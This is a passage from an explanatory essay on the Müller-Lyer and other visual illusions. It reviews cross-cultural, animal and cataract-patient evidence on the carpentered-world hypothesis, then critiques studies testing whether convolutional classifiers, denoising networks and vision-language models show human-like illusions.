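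Henrich and colleagues used the Müller-Lyer results as a leading example in arguing that psychology relies too much on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They called the illusion a "culturally-evolved byproduct". *Culture and Perception, part II* interprets the same data as evidence only that "what you see influences what you perceive", with no role for beliefs or symbols. This narrower interpretation is the useful one for classifiers, since they have training images but no culture.

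Measuring the two shafts doesn't make the illusion go away, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor used this as evidence that knowledge can't change what people see. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Diachronic Penetrability*, note that he left open whether years of visual experience could.

### Guppies, braille paper and cataracts

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. They mainly dispute the claim that experience peculiar to certain societies creates the illusion, which would mean that most people in history would not have seen it. They think many of their arguments also apply to the weaker claim that the environment strengthens or weakens a bias people would have anyway. The weaker claim matters more for classifiers, because an illusion of 20% in city networks and 5% in country networks would be an environment-specific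 bias even if every network showed the illusion to some degree.

Their first argument is that many animals see the illusion. Santacà and Agrillo (2020) rewarded guppies with food for swimming to the longer of two horizontal lines, then showed them equal lines with fins. The fish preferred the fins-out line, and control tests ruled out a preference for the fins themselves or for the larger figure. The guppies had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. From inside it, they could at most have seen corners of the fins-out kind, yet they also misjudged a fins-in line next to a plain one.

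Other researchers have found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys, horses and bearded dragons. Pepperberg, Vicinay and Cavanagh (2008), in *Processing of the Müller-Lyer illusion by a Grey parrot*, tested Alex, a parrot who could name colours, by asking him which of two differently coloured lines was bigger or smaller. His answers matched the human illusion in 32 of 50 tests. Another study found no illusion in British pet dogs, although they presumably see as much carpentry as their owners.

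Carpentry probably did not create the illusion in guppies. But Santacà and Agrillo's fish all came from the same sort of tank, so we can't tell from the experiment whether carpentry would have made their illusion stronger. Testing that would require raising one group among right-angled objects and another among pebbles, then comparing their points of subjective equality.

The guppies might also have learned the illusion from gravel and plants. Howe and Purves (2005) used a laser scanner to record the distance to every point in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They searched these images for places that fitted a template of either Müller-Lyer figure, then looked up the physical size of whatever matched. Fins-out matches were more likely than fins-in matches to come from longer objects. Adding scenes with buildings and other human artefacts did not change the strength of this tendency.

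Of these arguments, this one is the most damaging to the weaker claim. If people learn the illusion from these statistics, it should be equally strong in people who grew up in cities and people who grew up in the country. A defender could reply that city people spend much of their time looking at room interiors, which a collection of scenes may under-represent, or that people rely on a different regularity from the one the templates measured. Amir and Firestone don't claim that the illusion comes from scene statistics, but they think that if it does, evolution could have built in the bias, so that people wouldn't need to learn it.

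The illusion also occurs without straight lines, including with semicircles in place of fins, nine dots in three groups, and faces turned towards or away from one another. One of the older theories explains these cases easily. It holds that observers blend the length of the shaft with the length of the whole figure, which would make the fins-out shaft look longer whatever the fins are made of. But experience of corners could still add to this effect in the ordinary figure. If so, people from places with little carpentry would have a weaker illusion with straight fins but the usual illusion with dots, which a cross-cultural study using both versions could test.

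Touch is a further problem for Gregory's account, because a corner doesn't project onto a fingertip as a pair of fins. Suzuki and Arashida (1992) asked blindfolded people to trace raised lines on braille paper. The fins-in shaft had to be 30% longer than the fins-out shaft to feel equal, and 28% longer to look equal. In later work, people who were more susceptible by eye were also more susceptible by touch. Other illusions differ more between the two senses. The Poggendorff error was 1.5 millimetres by touch and 10.6 by eye, and the Zöllner illusion, in which short strokes make parallel lines look tilted, was reversed by touch.

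The close match for the Müller-Lyer figure suggests that much of the illusion has a cause common to vision and touch. Those participants also had lifelong visual experience, but Heller and colleagues (2002) found the touch illusion at least as strong in people who had been blind from birth. The touch version therefore doesn't require visual experience, though experience could still have a small additional effect on the visual one.

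The last of the five arguments concerns children who gained sight late. Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind* explains why this rare group is useful: newborns can't describe what they see, and adults can't discount what they have already seen. In *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset* (2015), Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues tested nine Indian children aged 8 to 16 who had dense cataracts in both eyes, apparently from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye and covered that eye for 48 hours. Shortly after the patch came off, every child chose the fins-out line as longer in every version of the figure, and the children also saw the Ponzo illusion.

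If each child had been guessing, the chance of all nine choosing the fins-out line on a single trial would be 1 in 512. Critics of the study, including Henrich, object to the small sample, the crude measure and the possibility that the children had seen more than anyone realised. The children may well have been able to tell light from dark, but that is far less visual experience than studying the corners of rooms. Gandhi and colleagues' result seems close to decisive against the claim that experience creates the illusion, and it is stronger evidence than Gregory's single patient.

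The crude measure is a bigger problem for the weaker claim. A child with a 5% illusion and a child with a 25% illusion would both say that the fins-out line was longer, so the experiment can't show whether the children's illusion was as strong as that of people who had always been able to see. Age trends give some indirect evidence. An illusion learned from corners should grow with exposure, but the illusion is stronger in children than in adults. Segall and colleagues acknowledged that their own age data didn't support the hypothesis, but argued that a real test needed younger children.

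### A second look at the cross-cultural data

Amir and Firestone also re-examined the original records, in which Segall's fieldworkers had described the buildings at each site. These descriptions match the illusion scores poorly.

| Sample | People | Housing or surroundings | Müller-Lyer illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| San, Kalahari | 46 | Semicircular windbreaks | Among the three weakest |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | 95 | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
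| Gold-mine labourers, near Johannesburg | 72 | A mine, with much of European origin | Among the three weakest |
| Ijaw, Niger Delta | 162 | Nearly perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
| Zulu, South Africa | 100 | Mostly round huts, about a quarter roughly rectangular | Slightly above average |
| University students, Illinois | 30 | Highly carpentered suburb | Strongest |

Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round dwellings, and Gregory was wrong to say the Zulu did not see the illusion. Nobody measured carpentry systematically. One person at each site filled in a questionnaire that included a rating of how far the inhabitants had adopted European and American ways.

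Some fieldworkers who ran the tests weren't sure what their interpreters had told participants, and one admitted wanting to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Segall and colleagues also excluded participants with suspicious patterns of answers, which removed more than half of some samples. One reason for exclusion was choosing the fins-out line every time, though someone highly susceptible to the illusion might honestly do that. With everyone included, the Zulu scored closer to the Western samples.

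These criticisms are fair, but they don't invalidate the data. Segall and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 1,878 participants and got substantially the same results. Confusion about the task should push answers towards chance and make every illusion look weaker, so it doesn't readily explain why many of the same non-Western samples had a stronger vertical–horizontal illusion than the Americans.

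Other cross-cultural studies are just as hard to use. Amir and Firestone reanalyzed Rivers's summary tables with modern statistics and found that only five of fifteen comparisons between groups were significant. Most of those five compared people who had used different versions of the instrument. One of the more reliable differences was between the Todas and the jungle-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas, and carpentry doesn't obviously explain it.

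They also cite *A cross-cultural study of susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions* (Smith, 1970), in which Smith tested four South African groups of 30 people each. Rural Xhosa participants were more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than urban ones, contrary to the hypothesis. Yet Smith summarizes the results as showing that less acculturated people were generally less susceptible to illusions, and that Xhosa and white undergraduates did not differ. That would fit an effect of schooling or practice with pictures at least as well as an effect of buildings.

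The records give little reason to believe that carpentry causes populations to differ in the strength of the illusion. They may differ for some other reason, but new measurements would be needed to find out.

### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

New measurements of other illusions do suggest large differences. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared urban participants in Britain and the United States with people in a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages. Their study more than doubles the number of illusions used to compare urban and rural groups, and they present it as a direct reply to Amir and Firestone.

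They report profound differences, including in the Café wall illusion, where staggered rows of dark and light tiles make parallel lines look slanted. The groups also differed in amodal completion, the tendency to see a partly hidden shape as continuing behind whatever covers it. Psychologists had assumed both were universal.

In the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern can look like rows of rectangular panels or a set of circles. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, Himba people from rural Namibia focused on the circles, while urban participants saw the rectangles first. Villagers and city dwellers differ in many ways, so this result alone doesn't show that living with round huts or square rooms caused the difference.

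The Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so neither answer is wrong, and the difference may come from where people direct their attention or what they think is worth reporting. Amir argues that upbringing affects attention and memory, which affect what people report seeing. A comparison of Chinese and American participants fits this view. It found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, but when describing pictures, the Chinese participants said more about the background and the Americans said more about the main object. The Café wall is harder to explain this way because its lines are parallel, so one of the possible answers is wrong.

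Earlier studies found a weaker Ebbinghaus illusion among the Himba than among English people, and a stronger one in Himba who had visited a town even once than in those who never had. These findings are some of the best support for the weaker claim, though the researchers didn't decide who went to town, and the number of visits made no difference to the strength of the illusion.

Reading is a clearer case of learning. When nonsense symbols replace some of the letters in a word, people looking from far enough away may see ordinary letters there. With Arabic text, this happens only to people who know Arabic. Nobody is born knowing the Arabic alphabet, so experience must create at least some tendencies in what people see.

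### Kittens among stripes

Researchers can't assign children to visual environments, but they have done this with kittens. In *Development of the Brain Depends on the Visual Environment*, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper (1970) kept kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent in a cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A wide collar stopped the kittens from seeing their own bodies. Afterwards, they behaved as if they couldn't see lines at right angles to the stripes they had seen. A kitten from the vertical cylinder would follow a rod held upright but ignore it when it was held horizontally. Blakemore and Cooper found almost no neurons in the kittens' visual cortex that responded best to orientations near the one missing from their cylinder.

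Later work made the effect look smaller. Stryker and Sherk (1975) repeated the experiment but sampled neurons more systematically. They did not find the change in kittens raised in striped cylinders, though they did find it in kittens that wore goggles with stripes inside. Sengpiel and colleagues (1999) mapped larger areas of cortex in kittens raised in a striped environment. The cortex still responded to every orientation, but up to twice as much of it preferred the familiar orientation as preferred the one at right angles to it. Such changes depend on exposure in the first few months of life.

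Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula would give no neurons to an orientation the kittens never saw. The two-to-one ratio suggests instead that much of the map develops without the relevant experience and that experience then adjusts it. The kittens' upbringing was also extreme. Every city has horizontal edges, so growing up in a city rather than in the country should make much less difference than the kittens' upbringing did.

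### Expectations for a network

The children in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment may have inherited a visual system that evolution had already adapted to natural scenes. A classifier has no such inheritance, so if it misjudges the Müller-Lyer figure, the cause must lie in the training images, the architecture and learning procedure that engineers chose, or the readout. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against learning as the cause of the illusion in children, but not in classifiers.

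The dot and touch versions of the illusion suggest one way a network could have it as a built-in bias rather than a learned one. A convolutional network might blend the shaft with the neighbouring fins regardless of which photographs it trained on. Zeman and colleagues found the illusion in a model based on the biological visual system.

It is less clear that a classifier could learn the illusion from corners. Howe and Purves needed a laser scanner to measure the lengths of the objects in their photographs, whereas a classifier receives only the photograph and a label such as "bus". It would learn to connect fins with distance only if that helped it predict labels. Even if it did, Howe and Purves's measurements suggest that it would learn much the same bias from photographs with and without buildings.

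People can also check what they see by moving. McCauley and Henrich describe experiments in which people stopped seeing some illusions after viewing the drawings from a glancing angle or walking around them, though the researchers have not shown this for the Müller-Lyer figure. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt within a couple of weeks. Fodor thought this was a special case, because a growing body must constantly readjust the link between vision and movement. A classifier that learns from still photographs has no body, and its training corrects a mistaken impression of depth only if the mistake leads to a wrong label.

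The kittens are a better guide to a network's sensitivity than to its illusions. A network that rarely sees horizontal edges should be poor at detecting small changes in them, perhaps worse than a kitten, because it has no inherited map of orientations. The networks that Benjamin and colleagues retrained on rotated photographs roughly fit this prediction.

The closest counterpart to the newly sighted children is a network that still has its random starting weights. If it already misjudges the shaft as people do, the illusion does not require training on photographs, although training could still change its strength. If the illusion appears only after training, researchers still have to compare the city and country copies to find out whether the choice of photographs matters.

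## Illusion figures shown to trained networks

An ImageNet classifier that receives a Müller-Lyer figure can return only one of its labels, perhaps "nail", so any judgement of length depends on the readout, the method used to extract that judgement from the network. Researchers have tried several readouts since 2013, and the results conflict, sometimes for the same network. Chatbots that accept images can reply in words, but *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) points out that their training data contain the famous figures and explanations of them.

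### Extracting a length

One readout matches the illusion figure to a plain line. The experimenter runs the figure through the network and records the activations of a late layer as a list of numbers, then does the same for plain lines of various lengths. The experimenter takes the plain line with the most similar list as the network's answer. If a fins-out figure with a 100-pixel shaft best matches a 115-pixel plain line, the illusion is 15%.

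This method needs no extra training, but it compares whole pictures, and the network cannot be told to attend only to the shaft. If the fins reach 15 pixels beyond each end of a 100-pixel shaft, the fins-out figure is 130 pixels wide, while the fins-in figure is still 100. A network that responded only to total width would match the fins-out figure to a longer plain line than the fins-in figure, and would appear to be subject to the illusion without misjudging the shaft.

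A decoder can target the shaft more directly. The experimenter freezes the classifier, attaches a small extra network to one of its layers, and trains this decoder to estimate the shaft's length from the layer's activations. Biscione and colleagues train theirs on the drawings with scattered fins and test it on assembled figures. A consistent error on the assembled figures could be an illusion, or it could be the decoder's own failure, since it was never trained on a fin touching a shaft.

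Researchers can instead train a model to sort drawings of two lines by which line is longer. This trains the model on the relevant comparison, but it may learn to use something other than line length. If wider figures in the training drawings usually contain longer shafts, the model can score well by using width, and it will then make errors when fins change the width.

The last approach compares activity at the target's location. Many layers roughly preserve the picture's layout, so an experimenter can measure the units that cover the central circle of an Ebbinghaus figure, first among large neighbours and then among small ones. This method uses no decoder, so the result can't be an artifact of one. But each unit covers an area, so it may respond directly to a neighbouring circle, and the rest of the network doesn't necessarily process a stronger response as a larger size.

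### A model that had seen no photographs

In 2013, Zeman and colleagues used HMAX, a model that imitates part of the brain's visual system and predates most of today's classifiers. Its first layer applies fixed filters for edges at twelve orientations and ten scales. The second keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so small changes in position matter less. The third compares the result with 1,000 stored patches taken from the training images, and the fourth keeps each patch's best match. A final classifier labels the top line as longer or shorter than the bottom one. Information passes through the layers in only one direction.

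The training set was 450 line drawings, each showing two horizontal lines with crossed fins at the ends. Crossed fins extend both inwards and outwards and cause no illusion in people. Zeman and colleagues randomly varied the length and angle of the fins to make total width an unreliable cue. In the control test, each line had outward fins at one end and inward fins at the other, and the model was right 90.3% of the time. In the illusion test, the top line always had outward fins and the bottom line inward fins, and the model classified the top line as "long" too often.

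The researchers measured the point of subjective equality for three angles between fin and shaft. A model that judged only total width would also show an illusion, because fins-out make a figure wider and fins-in do not. The average fin was 27.5 pixels long, so fins-out at angle θ add 2 × 27.5 × cos θ pixels to the width.

| Fin angle | Illusion if the model judged only width | Illusion in HMAX |
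|---|---|---|
| 20° | 52 pixels | 41 pixels |
| 40° | 42 pixels | 12.5 pixels |
| 60° | 28 pixels | None |

At 20°, the fins-out line had to be 41 pixels shorter than the other line before HMAX treated them as equal. Zeman and colleagues estimate the human figure at about 47 pixels for lines of this length. But as the angle grows, HMAX's illusion weakens much faster than the width shrinks, so a fixed reliance on width can't explain it. It also weakens faster than the human illusion, which persists up to about 80°. Zeman and colleagues suggest that feedback connections, or training on natural scenes, might bring the model closer to people.

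The model was trained without photographs, depth information or exposure to rooms, so the illusion in HMAX requires none of these. Zeman and colleagues also tested an older theory that blur causes the illusion, which is based on the fact that blurring a fins-out figure makes it physically longer. They examined the 20 features that most influenced one trained network's decision. Most carried fine detail, the opposite of what the blur theory predicts.

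In a commentary, *The Müller-Lyer illusion as seen by an artificial neural network*, García-Garibay and de Lafuente (2015) welcomed these results. They argued that a visual system like a primate's can produce the illusion without blur or a carpentered world, and proposed that people judge the size of the whole object when asked about a part. In their demonstration, a viewer can check that the ends of the two shafts line up vertically and still see one shaft as longer.

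A 2014 follow-up by Zeman and colleagues gives reason to doubt that HMAX's architecture produces the illusion. They attached a simple linear classifier to each layer and also to the raw pixels. The classifier already showed the illusion when it worked from pixels, and the bias was smaller after every layer of HMAX than it was at the input. The layers that discard exact position usually reduced the bias, but it rose again at the second pattern-matching layer, which compares the image with the stored patches.

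A linear classifier on raw pixels has hardly any architecture, since it only gives each pixel a weight and adds up the results. Longer lines put more ink far from the centre, so the classifier could learn to treat ink near the outer edges of the top half as evidence for "long". Fins-out figures also put ink there. Zeman and colleagues accept that their training drawings may contain a statistical cue, despite their efforts to remove such cues. García-Garibay and de Lafuente don't discuss the raw-pixel result.

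When Zeman and colleagues stopped randomly shifting the lines in their drawings horizontally, the illusion grew for both 20° and 40° fins. They changed the training and test images together, so this doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, the experiments show that a Müller-Lyer error can arise without photographs. They don't show how much of the error comes from HMAX and how much from the drawings used to train the readout.

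### ImageNet classifiers and plain lines

*Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* (Ward, 2019) tested VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet only to name objects, not to compare lines. On each trial, the network received an illusion figure and two plain items. One plain item was physically identical to the target in the figure, and the other differed from it in length or size. Ward took the network's answer to be the item whose activations, in the last layer before the labels, were closest to those for the illusion figure. People recruited online made the same kind of choice by eye.

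| Target | People's error | VGG-19's error |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer shaft, fins-in | −16% | −37% |
| Müller-Lyer shaft, fins-out | +22% | −5% |
| Ebbinghaus circle, large neighbours | −8% | +49% |
| Ebbinghaus circle, small neighbours | +9% | +59% |
| Ponzo, upper bar | +24% | No usable estimate |
| Vertical–horizontal, upright line | +1% | No usable estimate |

VGG-19 underestimated the length of both Müller-Lyer shafts, but its estimate was 32 percentage points higher for the fins-out shaft than for the other, compared with a 38-point difference for people. Ward counted this as the illusion. The network's estimates for the two Ebbinghaus circles also differed in the same direction as people's, but it overestimated both circles by about half, perhaps because it was responding to the whole display. It showed no sign of the Ponzo illusion. Its failure to show the vertical–horizontal illusion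 means little, because people barely showed it in this test either.

Ward considered whether total size could explain the Müller-Lyer result too. If so, the network should have overestimated both shafts, but it underestimated both. This rules out a network that measures only total size, but width could still account for the difference between the two figures if something else made both seem short. The shafts were 150 or 200 pixels long and the fins 20 to 40 pixels, so outward-pointing fins could widen a figure considerably.

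Ward repeated the tests on two other ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and Inception v3. Inception v3's Müller-Lyer responses did not differ detectably from people's. Ward suggested that a network might acquire this illusion just by learning to recognise objects, whereas the Ponzo illusion might require training in three dimensions or in navigation. The experiment can't settle this, because all three networks had been trained on ImageNet. If a copy with random weights made the same errors, learning to recognise objects would not be the cause.

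*Decoding Illusion Perception* (Zhang, Yoshida and Li, 2023) compared VGG-19 with ResNet-101, a much deeper convolutional network. *Optical Illusions in Assessing Deep Neural Networks and Human Vision* (Zhang, 2024) describes the method in detail. Twelve men adjusted finned lines until they looked as long as plain lines of 200 to 380 pixels. On average, they made fins-in lines about 15 pixels longer than the plain line and fins-out lines about 10 pixels shorter.

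Zhang then built two sets of figures that paired fins-in lines with fins-out lines. In the "perceived" set, people had judged both lines in each pair equal in length to the same plain line. In the control set, the paired lines were physically equal in length. Within each set, Zhang compared every fins-in line with every fins-out line by measuring the distance between the network's activations for the two. In the perceived set, fins-in lines were closest to their partners in both networks. In the control set, a fins-in line was closest to a somewhat shorter fins-out line, as the human illusion would predict.

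Total width would cause a mismatch in the same direction, since a fins-in figure needs a longer shaft to be as wide as a fins-out figure. Zhang's claim that the illusion is strongest in the early layers, because distances were smaller there, is harder to accept. Early-layer distances were also smaller in the control set, whose pairs look unequal to people. A layer can give small distances because its activations vary less overall, rather than because it treats two particular lines as the same length.

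When Zhang extended the test to eight networks, AlexNet (an early convolutional classifier), VGG-19 and ResNet-101 showed the human pattern. DenseNet-201 came close, while EfficientNet-b3, ResNeXt-101 and the transformers ViT and Swin showed no clear pattern. A related study, *Exploring Deep Neural Networks in Simulating Human Vision through Five Optical Illusions* (2024), used adjustments made by 13 men and tested 12 ImageNet networks. It found the effect in two VGG and two DenseNet networks, but not in AlexNet or the Inception networks.

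AlexNet had the illusion in one test but not in a very similar one, while Inception v3 was the closest to people in Ward's test but had no clear illusion here. Retraining is unlikely to explain the conflict, because these are trained networks with published weights. The readouts, the drawings and the human adjustments are more likely sources, and a claim that a classifier has the Müller-Lyer illusion needs support from more than one of them.

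The same study applied its distance method to the Poggendorff and Zöllner illusions. Every network gave small distances between each original figure and the version that people had adjusted. This is weak evidence for an illusion, because an adjustment often moves one line slightly and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so a network with no illusion would probably also give small distances. For the Zöllner figure, heatmaps showed that almost all the networks responded to the whole pattern instead of the lines people had judged, and the study treats that result as inconclusive.

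### Newer classifiers and transformers

The older tests mostly used convolutional networks from the 2010s. In results from March 2026, Biscione and colleagues used decoders to test 15 networks, including six vision transformers and several modern convolutional designs. Most showed no Müller-Lyer illusion, including the two that then had the highest scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour. A high score evidently doesn't guarantee a human-like error on this figure.

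Results for other figures were less uniform. Only some networks showed the Ebbinghaus illusion, while most showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks larger. But some Jastrow estimates were about ten times the true size, which no person would report. A decoder that is wrong by that much has probably failed on an unfamiliar arrangement, so an error in the same direction as people's is weak evidence of a human-like illusion.

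Biscione and colleagues' main results for each network come from the layer with the largest difference between conditions. If anything, choosing the layer this way should make illusions easier to find, so the absence of a Müller-Lyer effect is fairly persuasive. However, a small human-like effect in one layer could be missed if another layer had a larger effect in the opposite direction. They also found that results often varied a lot between layers.

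Their decoders learned to report shaft length with fins elsewhere in the picture, so total width should have been less useful to them than in a whole-picture comparison. This may be why the illusion that Ward and Zhang found largely disappeared. But the networks differed as well as the readout, so the readout alone may not explain the change. A fair test would apply Ward's matching method and these decoders to the same copy of VGG-19, with the same figures.

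In *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) compared two readouts from ImageNet networks shown the Müller-Lyer, Ponzo, Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf figures. In the Delboeuf illusion, a ring changes the apparent size of the circle inside it. Activity at the target's location followed the target's physical size, whatever surrounded it. When they decoded the overall pattern of activity instead, they found human-like errors in the deeper layers.

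This is a preliminary conference abstract without effect sizes, but it helps explain the conflicts. A network can represent the target correctly in one place while the overall pattern of activity also reflects the inducers, and a decoder that reads the whole pattern may mix the two. Whether this counts as an illusion in the network depends on which activity its later layers use. The location of the effect is also uncertain, since Jang and Sinha place it in deep layers and Zhang places it in shallow ones.

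### Networks that repair pictures

Some networks take in a damaged photograph and output a cleaner one, so an experimenter can check whether two identical grey patches come out different. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks on ImageNet photographs to remove noise, blur, or both. They then tested the networks on five figures in which the surroundings change how bright a patch looks to people. In White's illusion, for example, identical grey bars look lighter or darker depending on the stripes around them.

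| Training task | Human-like illusions with two hidden layers | With four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Remove blur | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove both | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The network's task and depth both made some difference, even though the training photographs were the same. A separate 17-layer network for removing noise barely changed the pictures. It shifted brightness in the direction people perceive for only two of the five figures, and by very little. The illusions in the small networks may therefore be side effects of crude image restoration that a more capable network can avoid.

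Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the shifts to the statistics of natural images. A network that removes noise has to use the surroundings to estimate what a damaged patch originally looked like, and surroundings that are informative in a photograph can be misleading in an artificial figure. This resembles the Bayesian account of human illusions. However, in a stricter test, they varied a colour on a neutral background until the network's response matched its response to the patch in a coloured surround. The resulting matches, measured in the same units as human colour-matching data, differed significantly from people's.

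Classifiers can also respond oddly to brightness figures. The scintillating grid has white disks where its grey bars cross, and people see dark spots flicker in them. Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, darkened the disks step by step and measured how far the activations of VGG-19 and ResNet-101 moved from those for white disks. The distance grew and then shrank, so the activations for white disks were closer to those for black disks than to those for grey ones. Perhaps grey disks blend into the bars while white and black ones both stand out, so the controls are important. In images without the illusion, Sun and Dekel rarely found the same rise and fall.

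*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) compares networks trained to remove noise with networks trained to classify. It uses 35 colour illusions, each containing two physically identical regions that look different because of their surroundings. Ranka and Chopra measured the difference in activity between the two regions at every layer, then divided its average across images by its standard deviation. This gives Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

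All six denoising networks reached at least a medium effect in some layer, and the classifiers showed weaker effects. The closest comparison is between two transformers that divide the picture into patches and were trained on ImageNet. DiT-XL/2, trained to remove noise, peaked at 0.711, compared with 0.288 for ViT-B/16, which was trained to classify. A larger classifier, ViT-L/16, reached only 0.207, so size alone doesn't explain the classifiers' weaker effect. Ranka and Chopra also checked that the gap wasn't due to the denoising networks normally receiving noisy images.

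They conclude that the training task matters more than the architecture, but their results from untrained networks make this less certain. Copies of DiT-XL/2 with random weights had a median peak of 0.364, higher than the trained classifier's, and one reached 0.741, higher than the trained DiT-XL/2's. The peak is the largest effect among 28 blocks of layers, regardless of direction, so it tends to be high even when there is no systematic effect. An older type of denoising network, trained on photographs of churches, provides better evidence. In one layer, the trained network had an effect of 0.952 in the opposite direction to the untrained copies, so random weights can't explain it.

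Ranka and Chopra also compared trained and untrained networks in an exploratory test with geometric illusions. As they made Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures stronger, the response of the trained church network changed steadily, with rank correlations of 0.976 and 1.000. Untrained networks also reached correlations of about 0.95, though the direction of the change varied from one set of random weights to another. A response that changes smoothly with the strength of the figure is therefore not enough to show a learned illusion, because it requires no training on photographs, although a consistent direction might require it.

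None of this affected the output image. When Ranka and Chopra transplanted activity from an illusion image into the processing of a matched image without the illusion, the output pixels did not shift measurably, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues' method would have found no illusion in these networks. In a classifier, the equivalent would be an error in how the middle layers represent size or colour that does not affect the label.

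### One environment at a time

Ward and Zhang tested several architectures, but all the networks had trained on ImageNet, so the results, however human-like, can't be compared with those of networks trained in a second environment. The error could come from the photographs, from learning to classify objects of any kind, from the architecture or from the readout, and any of these would produce the same measurement.

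Biscione and colleagues included networks trained on different data, but these networks also differed in size and design. Untrained copies would at least show whether training contributed anything. A single untrained copy would not be enough, because in Ranka and Chopra's results for DiT-XL/2, one set of random weights gave twice the median effect.

Three of Ranka and Chopra's denoising networks, all of the same general type, also allow a rough comparison of training environments. One was trained on photographs of churches, one on bedrooms and one on celebrities' faces. The face network's peak effect, 0.722, was comparable to the church network's, although the layers with the strongest effects varied with the training photographs. Because churches are full of right angles and faces have hardly any, this result gives little support to the idea that carpentry determines the size of the bias.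 However, the carpentered world hypothesis makes no prediction about colour illusions, which were the kind tested here, and the networks were not classifiers.

HMAX made the Müller-Lyer error after training on a few hundred drawings, so finding the same error in an ImageNet classifier is not evidence that the classifier learned it from the corners of photographed rooms. The raw-pixel result suggests that a readout trained on line drawings can be enough by itself to produce the error. The usual interpretation of the HMAX result, that a suitable architecture can be enough, may therefore overstate the architecture's role.

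Deliberate training can give a network an illusion. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kubota and colleagues trained convolutional networks on people's judgements of illusion figures. The networks matched the judgements closely and sometimes exaggerated them. To find out whether ordinary surroundings can have the same effect without anyone supplying the wrong answers, researchers have to control what a network sees during training. *Spatial Simulation of the Müller-Lyer Illusion Genesis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, for example, uses virtual rooms.

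## Vision-language models asked about illusions

Anyone can ask a vision-language model in plain words which of two lines is longer, without a separate readout. These models join an image encoder, typically a vision transformer, to a language model like those behind chatbots. A connecting stage turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside words (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*). People now use these models for much of the work that once needed a dedicated classifier, because they can ask whether a photograph shows a bus or a tractor without training a model.

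The convenience has a cost, because a model that has read about the famous illusions may answer without relying on the picture.

### Three ways to answer

When asked whether the two shafts in a standard Müller-Lyer figure are the same length, a model might misjudge them as people do, measure them correctly, or recognise the figure and repeat the textbook fact that they are equal. The last two both lead to the answer "yes". To distinguish between the possibilities, researchers change the figure and repeat the question.

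| What the model does | Equal shafts with fins | Very unequal shafts with fins | Equal shafts, no fins | Fins, no shafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges the shafts as people do | No | No | Yes | Nothing to compare |
| Measures correctly | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing to compare |
| Recognises the figure and recalls the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wording of the question also matters. If asked which shaft *looks* longer, a model that has memorized the textbook answer, the fins-out shaft, will appear susceptible to the illusion.

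Early tests lacked most of these controls. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023), Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested four families of models on 100 illusion images whose targets were physically identical. In one task, they asked the models whether two targets were the same, first without the inducers and then with them. On average, the models gave the human pattern, "same" and then "different", in 15.6% of cases, and "same" both times in 35.4%. The remaining half were unusable, mostly because the model couldn't tell that the targets matched even without the inducers. The 35.4% is the share of cases in which the models showed no illusion, although Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* reports it as accuracy.

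The models answered most like people on perspective illusions, in which one object seems farther away and therefore larger. Asked to draw a box around a target such as "the smaller orange ball", the two models capable of the task matched people in up to 75% of perspective cases, according to Scientific American. The category had only ten images, made from two originals, so this is limited evidence that models learn to expect depth from photographs. In the two question-and-answer tasks that used mirrored pairs of images, no model matched people on more than 14% of pairs overall, although choosing sides at random would give about 25%.

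Larger models gave more human-like answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because these models are better at learning patterns in data that people produced. These could be patterns in how scenes look or in what people write about illusions. The targets were identical in every illusion image, so the results don't show which kind the models learned.

### Lines that really are different

In *The Illusion-Illusion* (December 2024), the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested eight models on figures that only resemble illusions. He altered ten classic illusions so that they were no longer illusions. For example, he gave the Müller-Lyer shafts radically different lengths and turned the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit into an ordinary duck. He showed the models the originals, the altered figures and simplified controls.

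The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the real illusions but also described most of the altered figures as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they described all or nearly all of the altered figures that way. They also called some of the plain controls illusions. The other five models did poorly on everything, so their answers provide little evidence about memory. Ullman scored the answers himself and tested no people, but it seems unlikely that many people would mistake the duck for an illusion.

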